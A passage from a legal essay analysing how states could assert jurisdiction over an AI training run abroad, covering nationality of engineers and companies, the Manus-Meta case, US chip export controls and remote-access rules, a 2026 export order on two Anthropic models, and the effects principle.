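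The engineer can usually obey both states by resigning, because State C allows the training but does not force her to take part. Blackmer could likewise have obeyed both countries by returning to the United States. The two laws conflict only if State C orders her to stay in her job or punishes her for complying with State A. American employment law offers a possible model for such cases. Its ban on discrimination covers US citizens working abroad, except where the law of the country they work in requires the discrimination. But if the halt law included a similar exception, State C could exempt everyone on its territory by legally requiring the work to continue.

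State C also has a political complaint, even when the engineer can obey both laws. *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Li, 2022) describes how powerful states use unilateral regulation to advance their own moral or political positions elsewhere, and State C could fairly say that this is happening to it. I doubt that this complaint makes the clause unlawful.

### Are a few engineers hard to replace?

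The most damaging objection is that the clause binds only 120 of the 300 people. If the other 180 can finish the run, State A will have punished its own citizens without stopping it.

The usual reply is that the number of engineers matters less than their expertise, since only a handful of people may know how to keep a run of this size stable, and most of them may come from State A. Some indirect evidence supports this. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and no company would consider that for someone it could easily replace. But a company in a race might pay that much to avoid a delay of a few months, so the bonuses don't show that it would fail without the person.

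Other evidence suggests that nationality jurisdiction has limited effect. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Another state's nationality clause poses little threat to a country with its own supply of such engineers. Yangtze Memory was also selling more advanced memory chips by early 2025 than it had made in 2022. This is weak evidence about the effect of losing staff, since the company also lost access to American equipment and had strong state backing, but it clearly survived the loss of its American engineers.

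A nationality clause probably delays a project more often than it stops one. The delay would be longest if the clause took effect during a training run, when the engineers who understand the run's problems cannot easily hand over their work. It would be shortest if the company had a year's warning and used that time to hire replacements.

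## Which state an AI company belongs to after it moves

An order to the company itself would also stop the foreign engineers, since the company employs the whole team, pays for the chips and decides whether the run continues. But under the nationality principle, State A can give that order only if the company is still its national after moving its registration to State B.

### Three tests of corporate nationality

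A person usually gets a nationality from parents or birthplace. Lawyers need some other feature to tie a company to a state, and they mostly use one of three:

- Under the incorporation test, a company belongs to the state under whose law its founders formed it.
- Under the real seat test, it belongs to the state where its top managers actually run it.
- Under the control test, it belongs to the state of its parent company or its main shareholders.

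One state may use all three tests for different purposes. English law generally looks to incorporation to decide whether a company exists and who may act for it. In 1906 the House of Lords held that De Beers, a South African diamond company with mines in South Africa, was resident in Britain for tax because its directors controlled the business from London. In 1916 most of the law lords thought an English tyre company could count as an enemy in wartime because Germans controlled it.

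Incorporation is the easiest test to apply, because anyone can check the register, but it is also the easiest to avoid, by reincorporating elsewhere. Moving a company's seat is harder because its managers have to move too. The same owners can keep control after either move, but shares change hands constantly, and a listed company may have no majority owner.

### Barcelona Traction

The leading judgment on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's 1970 decision in *Barcelona Traction*. The company was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 but supplied electricity in Catalonia through subsidiaries. According to Belgium, Belgians later owned 88% of the shares. In 1948 a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt. Canada took up the company's case for some years and then stopped, so Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the Belgian shareholders.

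The Court rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one. Spain had allegedly wronged the company, so only the company's own state could bring a claim. Under the traditional rule, that was the state where the company was incorporated and had its registered office. The Court would look past the company to its shareholders only in special cases, such as when the company had ceased to exist. It worried that claims from several states at once would cause "confusion and insecurity" in international business.

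This appears to favour State B, but the case concerned diplomatic protection, which is a state's right to take up its national's grievance against another state, not which states may regulate the company. The Court's reasoning also casts doubt on the argument that a company which relies on State B for protection should have to obey only State B. The Court wanted a single protector because competing claims over one injury are hard to settle, whereas the law of jurisdiction has always allowed several states to regulate the same conduct.

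The Court also did not have to decide what happens when a company has nothing but a registration in its state of incorporation, because Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts and share register in Canada and had held board meetings there for many years. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, proposed an exception under which a company would belong to another state if that state's nationals controlled it, it had no substantial business where it was incorporated, and its management and financial control were both in the other state. This exception, like the Court's ruling, is about diplomatic protection.

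### Branches and subsidiaries

Large companies rarely operate abroad as one legal person. A branch is an office or plant that a company runs in another country without forming a new company there. A subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under the host state's law, whose shares the parent owns. If State A orders its own company to close a branch in State C, it is ordering its own national to act. A subsidiary formed in State C is State C's national, so if State A orders it to close, State A's only link to it is that someone from State A owns the shares.

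The American *Restatement* of 1987 accepted jurisdiction over branches for limited purposes but said that a state may not ordinarily regulate a foreign company just because its own nationals own or control it. It allowed exceptions depending on whether the rule serves a major national interest, whether it can work only if it covers subsidiaries, and whether it conflicts with the host state's law or policy. The first two factors favour a halt law, but the third weighs against it if State C has invited the data centre in.

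A French case from 1965 shows how a host state can resist orders that a foreign government imposes through a parent company. Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker two-thirds owned by an American company, had agreed to supply a French truck company whose vehicles were going to China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the sale. The French minority directors went to court, arguing that breaking the contract would ruin the company, and the French courts appointed a temporary administrator, who fulfilled the contract. The parent kept its shares but lost control of the subsidiary for those few months, and the Treasury dropped the matter.

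States can avoid some of this trouble by punishing the parent company instead of its foreign subsidiary. Since 2012 the United States has held American companies liable when foreign subsidiaries they own or control do forbidden business with Iran. This makes the law easier to enforce, but the objection remains, because the parent can comply only by making a foreign company obey American law in its own country.

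### How Manus left China

The best recent test of whether a company can leave its home state is the case of Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as market research and coding. According to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis for the legal publisher Chambers, Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started an earlier software business in Wuhan in about 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers reportedly built the early version of Manus, was established in April 2022. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed in about 2023. There may also be a holding company in the Cayman Islands, but public records do not confirm it.

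Manus launched in March 2025 and raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the company as dismantling its operations in China. By December 2025 it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and it listed no offices in China.

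On 29 December 2025 Manus, a Singaporean company, announced that it was joining Meta, an American one. The deal closed within days. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts its value at about $2 billion, though other press estimates ran to $2.5 billion and the parties never disclosed a price. China had no claim to Manus under the incorporation test, and had probably lost its claim under the real seat test six months earlier.

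### What China decided, and what it only considered

On 27 April 2026, the office in China's National Development and Reform Commission that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The official decision is one sentence long, gives no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted, does not name Meta. Nobody can appeal it, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final. According to O'Melveny, this is the first completed deal that China has ordered undone under its 2021 security review measures.

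China has not announced any finding under the other laws raised in the case. On 8 January the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, data transfer and cross-border acquisitions, a list that commentators have sometimes treated as a set of violations. The more careful Chambers analysis points out that the most often mentioned entry in China's technology export catalogue covers speech and AI interaction technologies only if they are specifically designed for Chinese or minority languages. There is no public information on whether any of Manus's technology fits that description.

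The travel bans on the founders are known only from press reports. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. It described this as guidance, not a formal ban. The commerce ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter. In August, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, relayed a Financial Times report that China planned to lift the bans and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Border rules that took effect on 15 September have since given China a formal power of this kind. According to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), officials can stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security.

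### The word "project"

Several lawyers have read a theory of nationality into the word "project" in the April decision. The office barred the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project", in Cheng's translation for China Daily (*China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project*, 2026). O'Melveny takes the word, used where one might expect a company's name, as a sign that China was looking past the corporate form to the Chinese business behind it. The Chambers analysis goes further and suggests that the office treated the Beijing company, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter.

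This may put too much weight on the word "project". Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project", where the project is the deal, not the business. Chinese investment rules use the same word, *xiangmu*, for any investment that officials have to approve, so if Xinhua's version is right, the office was using the normal term.

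### How an offshore sale became investment in China

China's Foreign Investment Law is better evidence of the country's legal theory. It covers investment activity within China that a foreign investor carries out "directly or indirectly". The 2021 measures apply this to purchases of shares or assets in domestic enterprises. They require a filing when a foreign investor would gain actual control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Kenneth Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that a holding below 50% counts as actual control if it brings material influence over the business's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

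The likely argument is that part of the Manus business was in China, that Meta gained control of that part by buying the company that owned it, and that the purchase was therefore an indirect investment in China. This argument does not require Manus to be a Chinese company. It is a claim about territory, like those many governments make when a foreign buyer acquires a local factory by purchasing its offshore owner.

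The first step is the weak point, because it is unclear what was left in China by December 2025. The Chambers analysis relies on the research that Manus's engineers did there and on Xiao's 28% stake in the Beijing company, but the record of that stake dates from early 2025, before the move. If the Beijing company still held code, patents or data when Meta bought the business, the decision is fairly ordinary. If everything had gone, China was claiming authority over a business because of where it began, which would be new. Zhou seems to accept this wider claim, arguing that moving to Singapore did not change the Chinese character of the business, since its technology, founders and data all came from China. The published decision fits either reading, so Manus is a poor precedent for any particular rule of corporate nationality.

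The Manus case is a better precedent for enforcement, because the parties obeyed. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, were planning a $2 billion buyback, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reported that Manus confirmed on 11 August that it was separating from Meta and would delete some user data generated since the sale. By October, Manus's parent company had raised more than $500 million. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) reported that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and that existing investors, including Tencent, took part.

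China could get this result without a persuasive theory of jurisdiction. Two of the executives were reportedly on its soil, and Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisers in China, though there is no public evidence that officials threatened that business. The companies might have ignored the same order from a home state that all the founders had left and whose market the buyer did not need. The order was also narrower than a halt law, since it restricted who could own Manus but allowed Manus to keep developing its product in Singapore.

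### The American headquarters and ownership tests

The United States has written tests for a company's nationality into its export rules. Since November 2023, these rules have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the company wants to use them. The same applies if the company's "ultimate parent", the company at the top of the corporate group, is headquartered in one of these places. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company therefore counts as Chinese under these rules.

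In 2025, exporters began to doubt whether the headquarters test was still in force. A broader rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations in January, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the broader rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the test was still in force. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) adds that "bona fide" data centre operators, a term BIS did not define, may keep using chips they already have until further notice. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies the same test to data centre customers.

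BIS uses a company's nationality here to decide which buyers need a licence. This test is easier to defend because BIS's authority comes from the chips and the exporter, and BIS does not claim that a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia is subject to American law in general. After mid-2025, Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and no known parent in China, so it was apparently not a Chinese company under this test, but Beijing still considered its sale a Chinese matter. A company that moves can be claimed by two states, or its old state can still claim it after a rival state has stopped treating it as belonging there.

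A separate American rule is based on ownership. BIS has traditionally treated the subsidiaries of an organisation on the Entity List or a similar list as separate companies that the listing does not automatically cover. The listing does cover branches, because they are part of the same legal person. A listed company could therefore easily evade the restrictions by forming a new subsidiary and buying through it. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50 percent rule, which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least half. If one listed firm held 30% of a chip buyer and another held 20%, the rule would cover the buyer even though neither firm controlled it.

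The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the extra two months, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents them as part of the same truce. For now, BIS again treats a listed company's subsidiary as a separate buyer unless the subsidiary is also listed.

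A law can set the threshold for foreign control below half ownership. The American law that forced the sale of TikTok's US business counts a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from that country hold at least 20% of it. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, kept 19.9% of the new joint venture. Congress treated ByteDance as Chinese even though it is a Cayman Islands company.

### Using the data centre's operator

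A developer often rents its chips from a cloud company, which has its own nationality, so State A may be able to turn to that company as well. Richardson and colleagues point out that the cloud company could keep records of who uses the chips, check a developer's promises about the size of its runs, and cut off a developer that breaks the law.

One study of 775 data centre projects estimates that the United States could have a legal claim, through territory or operators, over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. About 54% of capacity is on American soil, and American companies operate 48% of the rest, which adds another 22 points. Chinese companies operating outside China accounted for only 1% of the value in the dataset. The study ranks operators as perhaps the most far-reaching American lever after chip export controls.

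The 76% is a rough figure, partly because the 54% comes from a count of very large "hyperscale" data centres. A more serious, legal problem is that the study assigns each operator to the country of its headquarters and does not record whether it runs a site through a branch or a local subsidiary. Cloud companies commonly use subsidiaries. Where they do, the American claim is the contested kind that failed against Fruehauf-France, and the host state has a company of its own to protect. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries.

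In the example project, State A should therefore find out who runs the data centre in State C. If the operator is a State A company with a branch there, State A can order it to stop serving the developer, and the developer's nationality hardly matters.

### The example project after two kinds of move

The result for the developer depends on how much of it has moved. Suppose it has moved only its registration to State B. Thirty people, including its top managers, still work in State A, and investors from State A hold 60% of its shares. The managers and other staff in State A may later move to State B too.

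| Test | Only the registration has moved | Managers and staff have moved too |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | State B | State B |
| Real seat | State A | State B |
| Control by shareholders | State A | State A, until they sell their majority |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | State A | State B |
| 50 percent ownership | Covers the company only if owners on State A's list hold half | The same |
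| Origin of the business, on the wide reading of Manus | State A | State A, but untested |

State A is in a strong position if the company changes only its registration. The company would even meet the International Law Commission's exception, provided it does no real business in State B, because State A's nationals control it and run its management and finances from State A. State B could still object that it alone speaks for the company, but its link to the company would be little more than the registration.

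Once the managers and staff leave, State A can base its claim only on the shareholders and the company's history. Other states resist when a government uses shareholder control to claim jurisdiction over a foreign subsidiary, and State A's claim would be even weaker if the 60% belonged to hundreds of small investors who never act together. History is a worse basis than shareholder control because a company cannot change where it began, so a state that relied on origin alone could regulate a firm forever, whoever owned it and wherever it worked.

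American tax law takes a middle course. Since 2004, a company that moves its registration abroad can remain American for tax purposes if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it and it lacks substantial business in its new country. Under the regulations, "substantial" means that roughly a quarter of the group's staff, assets and income are there. A similar clause in the halt law would cover the example company if its old shareholders had kept at least 80%. It might still do so after the second move, because the company's staff might be in State B, its chips in State C and its customers in State D. States accept many overlapping claims in tax, but they may be less willing to accept an order to shut down a data centre.

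State A could also regulate the departure by requiring a permit before the company transfers its registration, code or weights abroad. Its right to do this is undisputed while the company is still incorporated and managed there. A company that left without a permit would have broken the law while it was still State A's national, and State A could later punish the breach by acting against any property or people still within its reach. Founders who expect such a rule can avoid it by registering in State B from the start.

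## Export controls that follow chips and software abroad

Even if a company has never had any tie to State A, State A could try to control its training run through the chips, since a State A firm designed all 20,000 of those in the example project. It could forbid anyone to use these chips for training above the stated level without a licence, whoever owned them and wherever they were. This is item-based jurisdiction, in which a state claims authority over a thing and, through it, over whoever holds it.

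### How a chip in Malaysia stays under American law

The United States has probably gone further than any other country in claiming jurisdiction over goods after they are exported. Its Export Administration Regulations continue to apply after goods leave American soil. If a Malaysian dealer sells an American server to a buyer in Thailand, the sale is a "reexport" and the dealer may need an American licence, even though neither party is American. The regulations also cover a "transfer (in-country)", a change in who uses an item or what it is used for within one foreign country, even if the item stays where it is.

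Foreign-made products can fall under the regulations if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%. They then need the same licences as American products. Products below that share, called the *de minimis* level, are normally exempt.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts is still subject to American law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule dates from 1959 but was little known outside the trade until 2020, when BIS used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, which relies on American tools and design software, stopped supplying Huawei that September. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced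 Computing* (2024) describes a later package, aimed at chip-making equipment and fast memory, that extended the rule to more foreign-made items.

Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a chip designed by a Californian firm can reach Malaysia without entering the United States. The chip still falls under American law through the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, which applies to every destination in the world. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while scrapping most of the January 2025 rule that had created it.

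It is hard to say which accepted ground of jurisdiction supports these controls. The goods are outside the state's territory, and some were never in it. Chips have no nationality, because states do not register them as they do ships and aircraft. The exporter may be a national, but the dealer who buys from the exporter's customer usually isn't. The effects and protective principles both depend on what the holder does with the goods, but a rule that covers every holder applies regardless of use.

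### The Siberian gas pipeline

European governments disputed the reach of American export controls in 1982. The Soviet Union was planning a 3,000-mile pipeline to bring gas to Western Europe by 1984 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982), was counting on European equipment that used American designs and technology. When Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that made the equipment under licence from American companies.

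When the ban took effect, European manufacturers were partway through contracts they had lawfully signed. In August, the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the new rules "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction" and unlawful under international law. Their main point about technology was that goods and know-how have no nationality, so a state cannot use them to claim authority over the people who hold them abroad. In a covering note, the European Community (1982) added that the measures also seemed to conflict with principles of American law.

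Britain and France told their companies to deliver. The United States responded by cutting several of these companies off from American goods. But Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982, five months after he extended them.

### The Sensor judgment

A French company ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations, for use in the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, a Dutch company in a Houston-based group, refused to deliver them because of the embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the president of the district court in The Hague considered three grounds on which international law might allow the United States to bind Sensor, and rejected all three.

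- **Nationality** failed because Sensor was a Dutch company under Dutch law, and a treaty of 1956 between the two countries also treated it as one. American shareholders did not change that.
- **The protective principle** failed because the embargo served a foreign policy aim, which the judge did not count among the interests that the principle protects.
- **Effects** failed because the judge could not see how a sale to the Soviet Union, by a non-American exporter of non-American goods, would directly harm anything inside the United States.

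The judge ordered Sensor to deliver. The judgment is the best-known judicial response to American export controls, but a single judge gave it in urgent proceedings, and it binds nobody outside the Netherlands. It is also less directly about technology than people sometimes suggest, because the embargo applied to Sensor through its ownership and the geophones were not American goods. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether the United States may control the resale of something it had exported. Judging by his reasoning on effects, American origin might have mattered. A halt law would also differ from the embargo under the protective principle, since State A would be concerned with its own safety and not with another country's politics.

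Companies have mostly obeyed the foreign direct product rule since 2020, but their compliance does not show that customary international law has changed since *Sensor*. A company that obeys because it needs American software has not conceded that the rule is lawful, and companies' opinions do not create custom. Governments have protested less than they did in 1982, perhaps partly because recent American rules exempt many products from allied countries with similar controls, which gives those governments less to object to.

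### The rule of November 2026

The newest American rule applies item-based jurisdiction to activity inside foreign data centres. Before it, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the controls in this way.

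In section 744.24 of the regulations, in force since 19 November, BIS makes the licence for a chip depend on who will use it, rather than declaring that renting out the chip is an export. Anyone who ships, resells or transfers the chip must get a licence once the data centre supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies caught by the headquarters test, such as Chinese ones. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

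Several details show how far the rule goes:

- The threshold covers "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as one system. An operator cannot stay under it by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among three buildings.
- A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold. This applies to whoever holds the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale.
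- There is no *de minimis* level. An American chip stays controlled inside a foreign-built server, however small a share of the server's value it represents.
- Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, which runs out on 17 February 2027. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS also lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control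 system. This puts pressure on host states too, through lost trade rather than a claim that they must obey American law.

China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The host states arguably have a stronger legal complaint than China, because the data centre operators who need the licences are on their soil. Some of those operators may also face legal trouble over earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, though Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of those projects as "contestable".

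### Twelve million units in chips

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of roughly 15,800. This is consistent with a January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule that puts the TPP of the H200, a version of the same chip with more memory, below 21,000.

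12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The example project has 20,000 chips. If they are H100s, their combined TPP is about 316 million, or 26 times the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough to exceed the threshold.

The threshold is low for a rule about frontier training. At 40% of their top speed, a fairly normal figure, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to do 10^25 operations, the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The 20,000 chips would need about two weeks. But TPP measures only speed, so the rule treats a customer who rents 1,000 chips for an afternoon like one who keeps them for a year. A halt law aimed at large training runs would do better to set its threshold in total operations and use TPP only to decide which data centres have to report.

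State A could copy most of section 744.24 but base the licence requirement on what the customer does instead of who it is. The operator in State C would then need a licence from State A as soon as it knew its chips would be used for a run above the stated level, even if it had bought them years earlier for something else.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department informed the American developer Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or to release them to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners in the United States and on its own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards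 that could let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify one company, usually in secret, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

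Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but it did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

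### Is a reply from a model an export?

Commerce cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, covers military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second citation odd, since the order applied equally to a Canadian accountant, and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses Commerce had in mind.

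Both provisions apply only if there is an export. Sending the weights abroad would probably count as one, because the weights are the technology. But a user of Fable never receives the weights. She types a question, and a server computes the answer and sends it to her.

For users inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's country. BIS had said in 2016 that merely possible access to a technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review compares this with distillation, which copies a model through its answers. It argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object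 code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

The government could reply that distillation at scale is arguably a slow way of taking the technology. It could also draw on a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a single answer might be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item, such as a weapon. That argument avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer, but the letter named the two models and no particular answers. Judging by the sources' account of the older BIS opinions, Commerce had the weaker case.

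Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, took the question to a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which a different American statute protects from some controls. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The November rule on chips did not settle the question either. It removed the only classification written for model weights, which BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced.

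### A worldwide effect without a worldwide claim

These arguments are all about American statutes. The order would have been fairly easy to defend under international law, even though it cut off users in every country. Commerce told an American company, Anthropic, what it could do, and Anthropic could comply from its own offices, so the order rested on ordinary territorial and nationality jurisdiction. A user in Lyon lost a service, but the order did not require her to do anything. France had little to object to, since states are generally free to decide what their companies may sell abroad, subject to their trade treaties.

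Control at the source works only if someone in the regulating state still controls the source. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would not have affected the copies. The developer in the example project has moved its registration to State B and trains in State C, so State A cannot simply send it a letter. But the chip designer is still in State A, which can order it to stop selling to the data centre, stop sending spare parts and stop updating the software that the chips need.

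| Order from State A | Who must obey | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sell no chips to the data centre | The designer in State A | Undisputed |
| Provide no spares or updates | The designer in State A | Undisputed, subject to treaties |
| Do not resell the chips without a licence | The data centre in State C | Disputed, but companies widely obey such rules |
| Do not use the chips for the run | The data centre in State C | Weak without consent |
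| Make no such chips with State A's software | A factory in another state | Weak, and disputed since 1982 |

### Does the buyer consent?

Supporters of item-based control argue that the buyer agreed to it. State A could have refused to sell the chips, so it should also be able to sell them on conditions, and the data centre knew the conditions when it signed the order. Private companies do the same when they license software for some uses and not for others. Supporters also argue that an export control would be nearly useless if it ended at the first foreign port, because a buyer could resell the goods as soon as they arrived.

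This works reasonably well for a first buyer who breaks a condition that existed at the time of the sale, but less well as the rule moves further from that case. Someone who buys the chips second-hand has not signed anything with State A. An operator who bought them before the halt law agreed, at most, to follow whatever State A might decide later, and an order for hardware is weak evidence of such a broad agreement. European manufacturers had the same complaint in 1982.

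A company's consent also cannot substitute for State C's. The company can give up its own freedom by contract, but not State C's right to decide what happens in State C. If the data centre's operator breaks the contract, the designer can sue or refuse further business, but the breach does not by itself entitle State A to prosecute the operator for conduct that State C allows.

Export controls on foreign-made goods are the hardest to defend, because they rest on a connection that nearly every industrial state could claim to nearly every data centre, and such a connection is hard to call genuine. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. If making a product with a country's technology were enough to give that country jurisdiction, the Netherlands could require a licence for nearly every frontier training run in the world. So could several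 other countries whose firms supply a step that nobody else can perform. China has already written similar claims into its own export controls.

State A can avoid much of this by punishing a breach only with a refusal to supply, as BIS mostly does when it threatens data centres with future restrictions. It then needs no authority over the operator. But the threat works only on an operator that expects to buy again, and a developer with 20,000 working chips may care more about finishing one training run than about its next order.

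Trade in nuclear material suggests a better arrangement. Before the United States exports reactor fuel, it makes an agreement in which the importing government promises not to enrich, reprocess or transfer the material without American consent. State A could ask State C for a similar promise about the chips, ideally before they ship, when it is most likely to get one.

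## The effects principle and harm that has not yet happened

State E's claim over the example project has to rest on the harm an accident with the model could do there. The most obvious ground is the effects principle, which covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. State A could use it too, if its claims over the staff, the company and the chips all failed. Both states face the difficulty that the training has not harmed anyone yet.

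A 2006 survey by the United Nations secretariat distinguishes the effects principle from objective territoriality, which requires an element of the conduct to occur in the state's own territory. Suppose State E makes it a crime to cause death with a dangerous computer program. A death in State E is then an element of the offence, so State E can rely on objective territoriality. But if State E forbids training above a stated level, the offence is complete once training on chips in State C exceeds that level, and anything that follows in State E is only an effect. Courts have not always distinguished the two principles. In *United States v. Layton* (1981), the Northern District of California used "objective" territoriality to cover acts abroad that were intended to cause harm in the United States and did cause it.

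### The antitrust cases

The modern effects principle comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. A Canadian company and several European producers had formed an aluminium cartel through a Swiss corporation. From 1936, members that produced more than their quotas had to pay royalties, and the quotas included metal for the American market. Judge Learned Hand treated it as settled that a state may impose liability on foreigners for conduct abroad that has "consequences within its borders which the state reprehends". He required both that the members intended to affect American imports and that the agreement actually affected them.

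Hand then made the second part easy to satisfy. Average imports had risen from about 15 million pounds in 1932–1935 to 33 million after the 1936 agreement, although they had fallen from 15.6% to 12.6% of domestic production. He accepted that nobody had shown whether the cartel reduced them. But because the members had meant to restrict imports, he required the Canadian company, which had better access to the facts, to prove that they had failed. State E would like to use this rule against an AI developer, which knows far more about its model than a foreign government does, but Hand shifted the burden only after the government had proved intent.

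In 1982 Congress limited American antitrust law over foreign trade to conduct with a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect in the United States. *Hartford Fire* (1993) concerned London reinsurers accused of agreeing to restrict the kinds of business insurance available to Americans. The Supreme Court again required both intent and result, saying that the law covers foreign conduct that was "meant to produce and did in fact produce some substantial ..." (quoted by Transnational Litigation Blog).

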